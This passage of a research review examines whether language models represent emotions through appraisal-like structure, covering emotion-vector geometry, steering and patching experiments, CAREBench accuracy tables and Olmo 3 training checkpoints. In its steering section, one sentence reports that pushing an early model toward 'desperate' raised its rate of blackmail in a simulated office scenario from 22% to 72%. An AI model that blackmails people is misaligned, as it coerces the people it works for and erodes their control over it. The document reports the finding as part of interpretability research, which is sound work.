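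A map drawn from these distances had a V shape, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Maps of human ratings often have this shape too, because strongly pleasant or unpleasant feelings tend to be intense. The models' maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. A much larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, gave a similar result.

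The maps used only comments that the models labelled correctly, which were 19% of the total for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. The wrongly labelled comments tended to lie between the emotion the raters chose and the one the model chose, as one would expect if the model represented them as borderline cases.

### What the words alone already contain

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement of their vectors surprising. They thought a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might show something similar. If so, we cannot tell from the arrangement whether a language model has a causal model of emotion or a table of associations.

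Hollowell tested this on the base model, and then on six versions of Gemma 2 in a second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). Before the first layer, a model looks up each token in an embedding table, where a token has the same entry whatever the context. Hollowell averaged these entries over the tokens of each story and extracted emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way. These vectors reflect which words occur in stories about guilt, but not the order of the words or what happened to whom.

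| Source of the vectors | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two-thirds depth | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Six Gemma 2 models, two-thirds depth | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Same six models, embedding table only | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.18 |

Squaring these correlations shows that in the Gemma 2 models, the words alone account for about 25% of the variation in human valence ratings, and the later layers raise this to 50% to 60%. For arousal, the words account for at most 3%, and the later layers for 13% to 45%. The network's computation therefore adds a good deal, especially for arousal, but a large part of the valence result comes from the words alone.

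The same caution applies to similarities between models. Hollowell fitted a map that could rotate and rescale one model's emotion vectors but not adjust any emotion individually. When the map was applied to an emotion it had not been fitted on, the result almost always landed nearest to that emotion's vector in the other model. This does not necessarily mean that the models share a detailed theory of emotion. When the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, comparing only which words the stories contained identified the emotion 88% of the time, as well as the maps did. Leaving out the names of emotions made no difference.

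Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's first condition for a world model is that a probe can read it from the activations but not directly from the input. Valence only partly meets this condition. The Tylenol result meets it much better, because the words are nearly identical and the difference appears only in the later layers.

The share of variation explained by the valence component also fell with model size, from 31.6% in the smallest base model to 26.7% in the largest. Its correlation with human ratings hardly changed. Emotion vectors in the larger models are thus spread over more directions, some of which might distinguish guilt from sadness, but nobody has yet established what these extra directions represent.

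### Steering preferences and expression

Changing a model's emotion representations provides better evidence than observing how they are arranged. In the essay *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (The Transmitter, 2026), Nicole Rust argues that if artificially activating an emotion representation changes what a model does, the representation is more than a by-product.

Adding a vector to a model's activations in this way is called steering. Sofroniew and colleagues used it to test whether emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and calculated a score for each activity from the model's choices. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high ($r = 0.71$),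 and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low ($r = -0.74$).

The researchers then added one vector at a time while the model read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, this effect closely tracked how strongly each vector had correlated with preference before anything was added ($r = 0.85$). The added vectors were large, half the typical size of the activations, so the experiment on its own might only show what an unusual disturbance can do. The close match with the earlier correlations makes it more likely that the vectors also influence the model's ordinary choices.

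A representation of valence alone could produce this result, since a model can prefer what it associates with bliss to what it associates with hostility without distinguishing guilt from sadness. Steering also affected misbehaviour in a way that valence alone can't explain. In one simulated office scenario, steering toward "desperate" raised an early version's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered it.

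*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced which parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produce emotional language. The researchers gave the model 480 short descriptions of everyday events and had it respond to each in six emotional tones, including anger and fear. For each event, they averaged the six sets of activations and subtracted that average from each set. This removed the effect of the event and left directions for the emotions.

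When the researchers added these directions to the model as it read new events, with no instruction about emotion, 91% of its responses expressed the intended emotion. They also identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each direction. Switching off only two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened the emotion's representation, and switching off up to 128 weakened it only slightly more. Adjusting the most important components together, as a circuit, raised the success rate to 99.65%, compared with 98.96% for simply asking the model for the emotion.

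The experiment is good evidence that the model has an internal mechanism for sounding angry or afraid. But the method removes the event before locating the emotion, so it cannot show how the model works out which emotion fits the event. A model could sound angry without knowing what would make someone angry.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied the emotion a model perceives in a text. They extracted emotion directions from artificial sentences and compared them with directions from eight sets of human-written text, including German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and Hindi short stories. The average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. A small trained module could also change the emotion a model perceived while preserving the meaning of the text.

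Yet classifiers that used these directions identified the emotion of individual texts only 39% to 47% of the time on average. The average direction for an emotion is very stable across languages and styles, even though many individual texts are hard to classify. Reichman and colleagues also found that information about emotion was spread across many neurons and layers, whereas in Wang's experiments a few neurons mattered most. The two results are compatible if a model uses many cues to recognise an emotion but needs few components to express one.

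### Concepts of emotion and emotions

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Anthropic found something real but described it wrongly. In their view, human emotions serve to interpret a situation according to how a person appraises it, and to reorganise the person's processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act.

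They find mixed evidence for the first function. Like Barrett, they stress that instances of the same emotion vary between people and contexts. A fixed vector for fear therefore "looks more like a learned semantic representation than a flexible emotional process".

This conclusion does little to undermine the claim that models understand emotion, because accounting for other people's fear requires a semantic representation of fear. Their point about variation matters more. Averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ, so the consistency comes partly from the method. To test whether the model represents different cases of guilt differently, researchers would have to compare the activations for individual stories and check whether the differences follow how the characters appraise their situations.

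On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotion vectors influence Claude's output the way any other feature of the context does, without narrowing its attention or changing how it weighs new information for any length of time. Anthropic's experiments did not measure such changes. A transformer calculates its attention from its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle affect what the model attends to. But this bears mainly on whether models have emotions rather than whether they understand them, since a psychologist can understand panic without feeling it.

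### Changing an appraisal inside a model

The steering experiments connect emotions with behaviour. A causal model of emotion also needs a link from appraisals to emotions, and Tak and colleagues looked for that link directly. They used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. Each writer had chosen one of 13 labels for how they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisal scales. The researchers gave the descriptions to ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which predicted the emotion as the next word. They analysed only the cases in which a model's prediction matched the writer's label, at least 2,700 for each model.

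The first step was to find where in the network the emotion appears. Linear probes identified it more and more accurately up to the middle layers, then improved little. In Llama 3.2 1B, their accuracy levelled off at layer 10 of 16.

An emotion that can be read from a model's activations may not affect its answers, so the researchers also copied activations from one description to another. Suppose the model would answer "joy" for one event and "anger" for another. If copying activations from the second into the first changes the answer to "anger", those activations carry the emotion that the model reports. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying activations from the early layers had no effect, but copying them from layer 10 onwards usually transferred the emotion. The attention units that affected the answer were in layers 9 to 11, and layer 9 was also the first in which the final token attended to emotionally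 important words. A control task on grammar depended on different layers.

Next came the appraisals. For each appraisal $a$, such as pleasantness or another person's agency, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicts the writer's rating from the activations $x$:

$$\hat r_a = q_a \cdot x + b_a.$$

The vector $q_a$ is the model's direction for that appraisal. In Llama 3.2 1B, these directions were related to the emotion directions roughly as appraisal theory would predict. For example, anger pointed toward unpleasantness and another person's agency.

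The most important step was to change an appraisal and see what happened to the emotion. Appraisals overlap, since unpleasant events are often someone else's fault, so the researchers first removed from $q_a$ everything it shared with the other appraisals. Call the remainder $z_a$. They added it to the activations at layer 9 with strength $\beta$:

$$x \;\to\; x + \beta\, \frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a \rVert}.$$

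When the researchers increased pleasantness, the model answered "joy" and "pride" more often, and when they decreased it, the model answered with sadness, guilt and anger more often. Increasing another person's agency produced more anger, and decreasing it produced more guilt. Increasing both the other person's agency and pleasantness led to joy, while increasing that agency and lowering pleasantness led to anger. In the exam example, making the failure seem like the teacher's doing moves the answer towards anger, and making it seem less like anyone else's doing moves it towards guilt.

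This result is the best evidence so far for the last of the six requirements, that changing the internal representation of an appraisal should change the predicted emotion to match. A simple valence scale could not produce this result, because anger and guilt are both unpleasant but responded in opposite ways to the same change.

There is another explanation, however. Let $w_e$ be the direction that the probe for emotion $e$ uses. Adding the appraisal changes that probe's score by

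$$\beta\, \frac{w_e \cdot z_a}{\lVert z_a \rVert}.$$

If the direction for another person's agency overlaps with the direction for anger, adding the first also adds some of the second. The model may then answer "anger" without having derived it from the appraisal. Tak's team removed the overlap with other appraisals but not the overlap with emotions. Their results show that appraisal and emotion directions overlap in most layers.

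The pattern across layers only partly fits this explanation. In the last layers, the overlap vanished and changing the appraisals had no effect, as the explanation predicts. But the overlap was strongest in the early layers, where the same changes did not produce sensible emotions. Tak and colleagues think that the middle layers overwrite changes made in earlier layers. The early directions may also be unreliable, since the probes did not detect appraisals well there.

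The order in which appraisals and emotions become readable doesn't help much either in showing whether the model derives emotions from appraisals. If it does, we would expect appraisals to become readable in earlier layers than emotions. The probes gave no clear sign of this, because appraisals too were hard to read in the early layers and strongly present only towards the last ones. A cleaner test would add to the model's activations only the part of an appraisal direction that is perpendicular to every emotion direction, and check whether the matching emotion still appears a few layers later.

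The evidence from the intervention is also narrow, because the researchers ran it only on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and only on events whose emotion the model had already named correctly. They counted how often each emotion appeared across all the events, which does not show whether each answer still made sense for its event. They say the appraisals inside the model might cause the inferred emotions, merely accompany them, or follow from them.

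## Whether models infer emotions through appraisals or match situations to labels

A language model that responds "guilt" to a story about a failed exam may have inferred that the student blames herself, or it may have learned that "guilt" is the usual label for students who did not study. Gandhi and colleagues scored only final answers, and a correct answer does not show which of these the model did.

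The routes come apart when the appraisal changes and the situation does not. Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ the person's appraisal of it and $e$ the emotion. If the situation affects the emotion only through the appraisal, then

$$p(e \mid s, a) = p(e \mid a).$$

For a model that matches situations to labels, information about the appraisal makes no difference:

$$p(e \mid s, a) = p(e \mid s).$$

If the student who did not study is convinced she would have failed anyway, only a model that works through appraisals should shift its prediction from guilt towards sadness. Real models can fall anywhere between using appraisals and matching situations to labels, and may use appraisals for some emotions but not others.

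### Real stories with the reasoning attached

*CAREBench*, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, can be used to check the steps between a story and an emotion label. It contains 1,000 true stories from people in the United Kingdom and the United States, each about a recent event that had affected them emotionally. A chatbot asked each person what had happened and assembled the answers into a narrative of about 95 tokens, which the person then corrected.

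The narrators next answered, in their own words, one question on each of five core appraisals of the event: how much it mattered, whether it went as expected, whether it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible. They also rated 22 more specific statements, such as "I am responsible for this situation", on a five-point scale. Finally, they chose as many emotions as they liked from ten positive and ten negative groups. They reported positive emotions in 456 stories and negative ones in 771, so at least 227 stories involved both. For each of 500 stories, five observers read only the narrative and answered the same questions as if they were the narrator.

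Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four smaller open models. Two of the open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3.5-9B, are general-purpose. The other two are PsyLLM, a version of Qwen 3-8B fine-tuned on synthetic counselling dialogues, and EmoLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on tasks such as sentiment analysis. The researchers switched off extended thinking, which had brought no significant gain in a pilot study.

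Each model wrote its explanations, rated the appraisals and chose the emotions in response to separate prompts, so doing well at all three does not show that a model used its appraisals to choose the emotions.

### Accuracy at each step

The table compares the models' and observers' answers with the narrators' own. For appraisals, lower numbers are better. Labels are scored with F1, which combines the share of chosen labels that were right with the share of the narrator's labels that were found. A perfect F1 is 1. One version of F1 averages over stories and the other over emotions.

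| | Appraisal error | Positive labels, by story | Positive labels, by emotion | Negative labels, by story | Negative labels, by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.564 | 0.449 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 0.639 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.556 | 0.475 | 0.630 | 0.500 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.430 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.617 | 0.511 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.395 | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.601 | 0.458 |
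| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.394 | 0.593 | 0.464 |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.443 | 0.224 | 0.322 | 0.532 | 0.345 |

Claude, GPT-5.2 and PsyLLM came closer to the narrators' appraisals than the observers did, but none came very close. If an error of 1 means the full width of the scale, as is usual, Claude typically missed by about 1.4 points out of a possible 4 and an observer by about 1.6. If the narrators' ratings were spread evenly over the five options, somebody who always answered "neither agree nor disagree" would have an error of $\sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.354$, slightly better than Claude's. The real ratings were lopsided for some statements, and always giving the middle answer would do worse on those. But this measure gives large errors extra weight, so a model can beat human observers partly by staying near the middle of the scale.

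Sun and colleagues report that models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty. This would matter a lot, because accountability separates guilt, anger and sadness. They point out that children also learn these appraisals later than they learn whether an event matters and whether it is good or bad. But for accountability, the weakness is real in Qwen, slight in GPT-5.2 and hard to see in Claude. Averaging the published errors for the four accountability statements gives 0.348 for Claude, about the same as its average for relevance (0.349) and lower than the observers' 0.388. The accountability average is 0.393 for GPT-5.2 and 0.456 for Qwen.

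Guilt was difficult for both human observers and Claude. When observers said that a narrator felt guilty, the narrator agreed 21% of the time, compared with 38% for Claude. Claude also identified 41% of the guilty narrators, while observers identified 31%. Both did poorly, but these results don't suggest that Claude falls behind people when it has to distinguish similar negative emotions.

Whether models are weak on positive emotions, as they are usually described, depends on the measure. Claude scored far below the observers when results were averaged over stories, but slightly above them when averaged over emotions. It identified 43% of the narrators who felt hopeful and GPT-5.2 identified 32%, compared with 60% for observers. This fits the earlier finding by Bhattacharyya and colleagues that models rated situations of hope in a less human-like way. Claude also attributed sympathy, which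 counts as positive here, far too often, and was right only 21% of the time when it did.

### Judging an explanation by its words

The appraisal explanations are harder to score than the ratings. Sun and colleagues first used three automatic measures of how closely a model's explanation resembled the narrator's. EmoLLaMA scored highest on all three, ahead of Claude, GPT-5.2 and the human observers. On one measure of shared word sequences, it scored 0.175, compared with 0.163 for the observers and 0.157 for Claude.

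That is weak evidence about reasoning. In one story, the narrator's friend had to have an old dog put to sleep. When asked who was responsible, the narrator said nobody was, since nature and age come to us all. An observer wrote, "It's just life." The two answers give nearly the same appraisal but share hardly any words.

Two people read the explanations for 100 of the stories and judged whether each was consistent with the narrator's. They found 57% of Claude's explanations consistent, along with 57% of GPT-5.2's, 50% of EmoLLaMA's and 45% of the human observers'. When picking the single best explanation, they chose the human observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. Neither set of figures is very reliable, because the judges often disagreed. They agreed on consistency in 62.5% of cases, only modestly better than chance, and picked the same best explanation in 22%.

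The individual cases are more instructive than the averages. One narrator described the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother, which everyone had expected, and said that at his age he knew how to deal with death. When asked whether the death had helped or hurt him, he said neither. The human observer wrote that it had hurt him because someone he knew had died, while Claude wrote that it had not really hurt him. In this case, the human matched the situation to its usual emotion, while Claude took account of how the man saw it.

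In another story, a couple relived a traumatic birth during a doctor's appointment and left with a promising diagnosis. The husband said things had gone pretty much as expected. Claude, writing as him, gave a plausible but inaccurate account in which the tears caught him off guard and he had not expected to leave with hope.

### Supplying the missing step

If a model can use appraisals but has trouble inferring them, telling it how the narrator appraised the event should help. Sun and colleagues added either the narrator's or the model's own explanation to the story and measured the change. Negative numbers below are improvements in the first two columns and losses in the last two.

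| Model | Appraisal error, with narrator's reasoning | Appraisal error, with own reasoning | Negative labels by story, with narrator's reasoning | Negative labels by story, with own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.019 | +0.017 | −0.009 | −0.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.022 | +0.011 | −0.003 | −0.103 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | −0.036 | +0.020 | −0.010 | −0.048 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.052 | −0.033 | +0.005 | −0.073 |
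| PsyLLM | −0.002 | +0.022 | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| EmoLLaMA | −0.009 | +0.001 | +0.009 | −0.017 |

Giving the models the narrator's reasoning improved all their appraisal ratings, though only very slightly for PsyLLM. The researchers also gave the four open models the reasoning for one core appraisal at a time. Explanations about accountability, control or certainty mostly improved the ratings of the matching statements, so the models were not just responding to having more text.

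The models' own reasoning made appraisal ratings worse in five of the six models and negative labels worse in all six. GPT-5.2's score on negative labels fell from 0.630 to 0.527, below the human observers' score. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models wrote in exaggerated emotional language. For example, one narrator whose favourite basketball team had lost said he had not been in control because he was only watching from home. Claude described him as "completely powerless and frustrated". A model that then treats this description as a fact about the narrator will overestimate how bad he felt.

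The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Let $S$ be the story, $E$ the narrator's emotion and $\hat{R}$ the reasoning that a model produces from the story alone. Then

$$I(E; \hat{R} \mid S) = 0,$$

meaning that the model's reasoning cannot contain any information about the narrator that the story lacks. It can help only by drawing out what is already there. The narrator's explanation does contain new information, so the improvement it brings shows that models can read an appraisal, not that they could have inferred it.

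But $\hat{R}$ made the labels worse. If the models normally reached their labels through sensible appraisals, writing those appraisals down first should have left the labels roughly the same. The decline suggests that the models usually reach their labels some other way, or that their written explanations are a bad record of the appraisals they use, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

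The results for ratings fit the appraisal reading less well. When the researchers gave the models the narrator's 22 actual ratings, predictions of emotional intensity generally improved, but the score for negative labels hardly changed. The changes ranged from −0.013 for GPT-5.2 to +0.029 for Claude. A model that maps appraisals to emotions well should benefit from knowing exactly how the narrator rated control, responsibility and fairness.

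However, a model that infers emotions through appraisals might not benefit much from being given appraisal ratings if appraisals are only loosely related to emotion words in people, as Yeo and Ong's review suggests. To tell whether the language models failed to use the ratings or the ratings contained little information about the emotion labels, we would need to know how well a statistical model fitted to the human data can predict the labels from the ratings.

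### Exchanging one person's reasoning for another's

Sun and colleagues also replaced the narrator's reasoning with an observer's. If the student rates her own responsibility for failing the exam at 5, and an observer who blames the teacher rates it at 2, the human change is −3. If a model's rating drops from 5 to 3 when it receives the observer's reasoning, its change is −2, which is in the right direction but too small. The researchers correlated the human and model changes across all the replacements.

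For Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the correlations were moderate to strong on most of the 22 statements. They were weaker for Llama and PsyLLM, and close to zero for EmoLLaMA. Llama and PsyLLM had still labelled negative emotions better than human observers when given only the story, and EmoLLaMA had come within 0.032 of the observers on the same measure. EmoLLaMA's output hardly depended on what anyone thought of the event, so the obvious explanation is that it matches situations to labels. Sun and colleagues conclude more generally that some models rely on association instead of appraisal.

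The swap is less clear evidence about the three responsive models. If the new reasoning says "I had no control", a model can lower its rating for control simply by repeating what it read. The effect on emotions is a better test. Emotion responses were strongest for the appraisals of whether the event mattered and whether it was good or bad for the person, which mostly reflect valence. But Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen also changed their negative labels in line with people for most other appraisals, which is harder to explain by valence alone.

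The reasoning texts differ in tone as well as content. An observer who thinks an event was somebody else's fault may write more angrily about it, and a model could pick up the anger without using the blame. Tak and colleagues avoided this problem by changing appraisals in a model's activations instead of its text, though only in a very small model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to the swap does not prove causal reasoning. Insensitivity is more informative, because a model can't be using an appraisal if changing it has no effect.

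### What the fine-tuned models gained

PsyLLM had the lowest appraisal error of the six models, 0.349, but did worse than the general-purpose Qwen at labelling both positive and negative emotions. EmoLLaMA's explanations shared the most words with the narrators', but its ratings and labels were the worst. Neither model's advantage at an early step carried over to later steps, as would be expected if each step informed the next.

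The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning caused the two models' errors, because it doesn't include the models they were fine-tuned from. PsyLLM started from Qwen 3-8B, which is older than the Qwen 3.5-9B in the comparison, and EmoLLaMA started from Llama 2, which is older still. When EmoLLaMA labelled a narrator angry, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 40% of the angry narrators and 6% of the excited ones. It may have learned to give fewer labels than people do. PsyLLM's low error on appraisals could come from training on counselling dialogues, or from the kind of caution that this measure rewards.

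### Appraisals stated outright in a game

Models seem to have learned in general which appraisals go with which emotions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites several studies, including one by Thejll-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in which models reproduce the relations that theory predicts. These results do not show that models apply the relations to a particular person.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested the application directly. They wrote 432 short texts, set in the *Golden Balls* game show, a business deal or a romantic commitment, in which two people promise to cooperate and each then keeps or breaks the promise. They also varied whether one person considered the outcome fair and whom that person held responsible, and they used few openly emotional words. Four models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini, rated that person's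 appraisals and emotions and picked the main emotion out of six.

The models picked the emotion that theory predicts in 52% to 58% of the texts, where guessing would give 17%. Gemma did best, and o3-mini, the only one built for extended reasoning, came second. The models' anger ratings depended on the outcome and on fairness. In some models, a statement that the person felt unfairly treated was enough to produce a high anger rating whatever the outcome. Responsibility hardly affected the ratings. A player who cooperated and was betrayed should be angriest when he holds the other player responsible, but the models' ratings did not follow this pattern.

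The models had understood the texts, since their ratings of who was responsible and how fair the outcome was matched what the texts said. But they did not use their appraisal of responsibility to infer the emotion. This is about the clearest evidence for the sceptic in this group of studies, because the models could perform each step but did not connect the two.

Yeo and Jaidka interpret the results as fast, heuristic thinking rather than deliberate reasoning. This seems right for responsibility but is less convincing for fairness. In appraisal theory, judging something unfair leads to anger, so a model that follows the rule "unfair, therefore angry" is using an appraisal, if a little mechanically.

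Yeo and Jaidka also ran the task in reverse, giving the models 150 texts that stated the emotion and asking for the outcome. For anger, disappointment and regret, the models mostly answered that the player had cooperated and been betrayed. Yeo and Jaidka count this as confusing similar emotions, but their own theoretical predictions link all three to that outcome. The models' omission was mutual betrayal, which they rarely chose even though the same predictions also link it to disappointment.

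The correct answers all came from theory, not people, and Yeo and Jaidka do not present them as universal truths. People often disagreed with theory in Gandhi's experiment too, so disagreeing with it in nearly half the cases might be normal human behavior. All four models are also small or old by now, and nobody has repeated the test on a model close to current ones.

Another way to test whether models use appraisals is to add appraisal cues to their prompts. Wang, Teotia and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction*, had eight models predict emotions in four collections of dialogues. The prompts drew attention to what a speaker expected, to how those expectations had been violated, or to both. Cues about expectations improved accuracy by at most 2.4%, and cues about violations alone often reduced it. The models also predicted "no change" in a speaker's emotion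 too often. Feelings usually last longer than one remark, so that prediction is often right, and a model can make it without appraising what has just been said.

### Where observers disagree

Five observers who read about the exam might rate the student's responsibility at 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. A model that answers 3 every time matches their average but doesn't reproduce their disagreement. A world model of emotion that allows for differences between people should reproduce both.

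In *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled appraisal ratings from a model and compared their mean and variance with those of human ratings. Their main data set has 1,200 short descriptions of events, each rated by five people on 21 appraisal dimensions.

| | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common rating | 1.275 | 0.883 |
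| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.926 | 0.820 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 0.852 | 0.736 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on similar events | 0.665 | 0.837 |

A system that always gives the most common rating has zero variance, so its error in the variance, 0.883, is the average human variance. Qwen reduced this error by a sixth and the error in the mean by a third. DeBERTa, a much smaller network that Zhou and colleagues trained on rated events, halved the error in the mean but barely changed the error in the variance.

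Even Qwen's small gain is hard to interpret, because raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, can make its answers more varied even if it can't predict who will disagree about what. Zhou and colleagues ran a more informative test by giving the models each rater's demographic details and scores on five personality traits. For Qwen 2.5-7B, this lowered the error in the mean from 0.919 to 0.826 and the error in the variance from 0.817 to 0.756. For Llama 3.1-8B, it lowered the error in the variance by only 0.009 and made the error in the mean clearly worse. Asking the models for a confidence score with each rating, or having them rank the possible ratings, brought their answers no closer to the human distribution overall.

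Sun and colleagues used the observers in *CAREBench* to examine whether models' answers vary most where people's do. They tested only the four open models. With repeated sampling, the rank correlation between a model's variance and the observers' was 0.20 for Qwen and between −0.06 and 0.09 for the others. In 3% to 5% of stories, the appraisal on which a model's answers varied most was also the one on which observers disagreed most. Picking one of the 22 appraisals at random would match 4.5% of the time. Descriptions of the observers' backgrounds and personalities helped little. Adding written appraisal reasoning raised the correlation in three of the four models, but never above 0.28.

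Five observers give only a rough estimate of variance. If ratings followed a bell curve, the estimate's standard error would be about 70% of the true variance, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. The models may therefore be somewhat better than their scores suggest, but they are unlikely to be good.

People disagree in consistent ways, so models also can't be excused on the grounds that human disagreement is just noise. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, 72 people rated scenarios as if the events had happened to them. Agreement between them was modest (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But how a person's ratings differed from other people's in one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how they differed in the other half. People have habits of appraisal that carry over from one event to the next, such as seeing most setbacks as their own fault.

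Age, country and five personality scores may not predict such habits well. A fairer test would show a model how one observer rated ten stories and have it predict her rating of an eleventh. If she tends to blame the person in the story, a model that uses appraisals should infer this from her earlier ratings and predict that she will see more guilt than other observers do in a story about a failed exam.

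## Which training stage produces the structure

The three training methods that Bhattacharyya and colleagues named could have different effects on what a model learns about emotion. To separate these effects, researchers have to ask one model the same questions before and after each stage.

Researchers offered early explanations without making comparisons of this kind. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) reports how three OpenAI models answered a clinical questionnaire of 18 stressful stories, each told in three stages. In one story, colleagues accuse the reader of not doing their share of the work. One question asks how important it is to remain calm and composed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the highest rating every time. The 100 adults in an earlier study did not, and their ratings in stories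 of conflict fell as the conflict went on. The researchers guessed that RLHF caused the difference.

Their third model, text-davinci-003, counts against that guess. They report that it had also gone through RLHF, yet its ratings fell over time as people's did. Chat training is a more likely cause, since OpenAI had also optimised ChatGPT and GPT-4 for chat, but the study included no version of either model from before that training. A chatbot trained to be composed might also answer as itself rather than as the person in the story, in which case its ratings would be poor evidence of what it understands.

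### Six checkpoints of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI made a better test possible by releasing Olmo 3, a family of open models, with checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of training. *Too Categorical to be Human* reports how six checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about appraisals. Each prompt describes one of 270 everyday scenarios, names the emotion the person felt, and asks for a rating from 1 to 11 on one of 17 appraisal scales, which makes 4,590 questions per checkpoint.

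Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the same family for another reason and describe its training data:

| Checkpoint | Latest training data | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Broad text, 6 trillion tokens in all | Predicting the next token |
| Mid-trained | Curated text, 100 billion tokens in all | Predicting the next token |
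| Base | Text in longer stretches | Predicting the next token |
| SFT | About 2.2 million example answers | Predicting the next token of the answer |
| DPO | About 260,000 pairs of answers | Favouring the better answer of each pair |
| Instruct | Mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks | Passing an automatic check |

The main measure is the separation ratio, the average distance between different emotions' appraisal profiles divided by the average spread within one emotion, such as across different cases of guilt. It was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for eight finished models that the same researchers tested. The models' emotions are therefore further apart than people's, relative to the variation within each emotion.

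In Olmo, the spread within an emotion was significantly below the human level at every checkpoint. The separation between emotions changed much more. After pretraining, the separation ratio was even lower than people's. It changed most at mid-training, and by then the model already had the sharp categories of a finished model. None of the three post-training stages meaningfully changed either quantity.

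On this evidence, fine-tuning and preference training neither create nor destroy the structure. The stage names give only approximate timing, though. The pretrained checkpoint comes from step 999,000 of its stage and the mid-trained one from step 9,000 of the next. Since these are round numbers, the checkpoints were probably saved at regular intervals, so the jump between them may include some late pretraining and leave out part of mid-training.

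### The same objective with different text

The most obvious change in mid-training that could explain the jump is the text. Developers also usually reduce the size of each parameter adjustment in this stage, which can improve a model by itself. A new objective cannot explain the jump, because mid-training still uses next-token prediction. The amount of extra training is unlikely to explain it either, because mid-training adds less than 2% to the number of tokens.

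*Too Categorical to be Human* describes the mid-training data as reasoning-heavy. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, six collections of synthetic reasoning make up almost 7% of the mix. These are mostly worked solutions and "reasoning traces", in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. But another 6% consists of instructions paired with answers, and about a sixth of that was originally assembled for the supervised fine-tuning of an earlier model, Tulu 3. Olmo was therefore trained with the next-token loss on some of what people would call fine-tuning data before post-training began.

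This makes it hard to say which method produced the structure. If the example answers had been added two stages later, training on the same text would count as supervised fine-tuning. The choice of training text seems to strongly affect whether next-token prediction can teach a model to distinguish guilt from sadness, just as it affected what Dalla Riva's small networks learned about brackets.

Reasoning text and instruction data might help in different ways. Worked solutions could teach a model to connect the facts of a situation with a conclusion, such as that a student is to blame for her exam result. Question-and-answer data could simply teach it to answer the question it is given. The Olmo comparison can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to continue training one pretrained checkpoint separately on several mixes of equal size: ordinary text, ordinary text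 with reasoning, ordinary text with instructions, and ordinary text with both.

### Whether an early base model can use a rating scale

The second explanation matters because a model can have learned a good deal about guilt and still be unable to express it as a number from 1 to 11. To address this, the researchers removed the prompt's request for a structured answer and asked only for a number. They also read the rating from the model's probabilities for the eleven possible answers, so a base model could receive a score even if it tended to generate extra text.

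These precautions deal with the format of the answer but not with the meaning of the scale. Suppose the pretrained checkpoint tends to answer 5 whatever the question is. Its ratings for guilt would then vary little and differ little from its ratings for sadness. The study found this low spread and low separation after pretraining. The low spread is therefore weak evidence that the model had a uniform concept of guilt, because the model may not have been answering the question.

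Using only a narrow part of the scale would not alone produce this pattern, because halving every difference between ratings would halve both distances and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio was low, so the ratings probably depended little on which emotion the prompt named. Either the model had not yet learned how guilt and sadness differ, or it had learned this but could not apply it to a question about responsibility.

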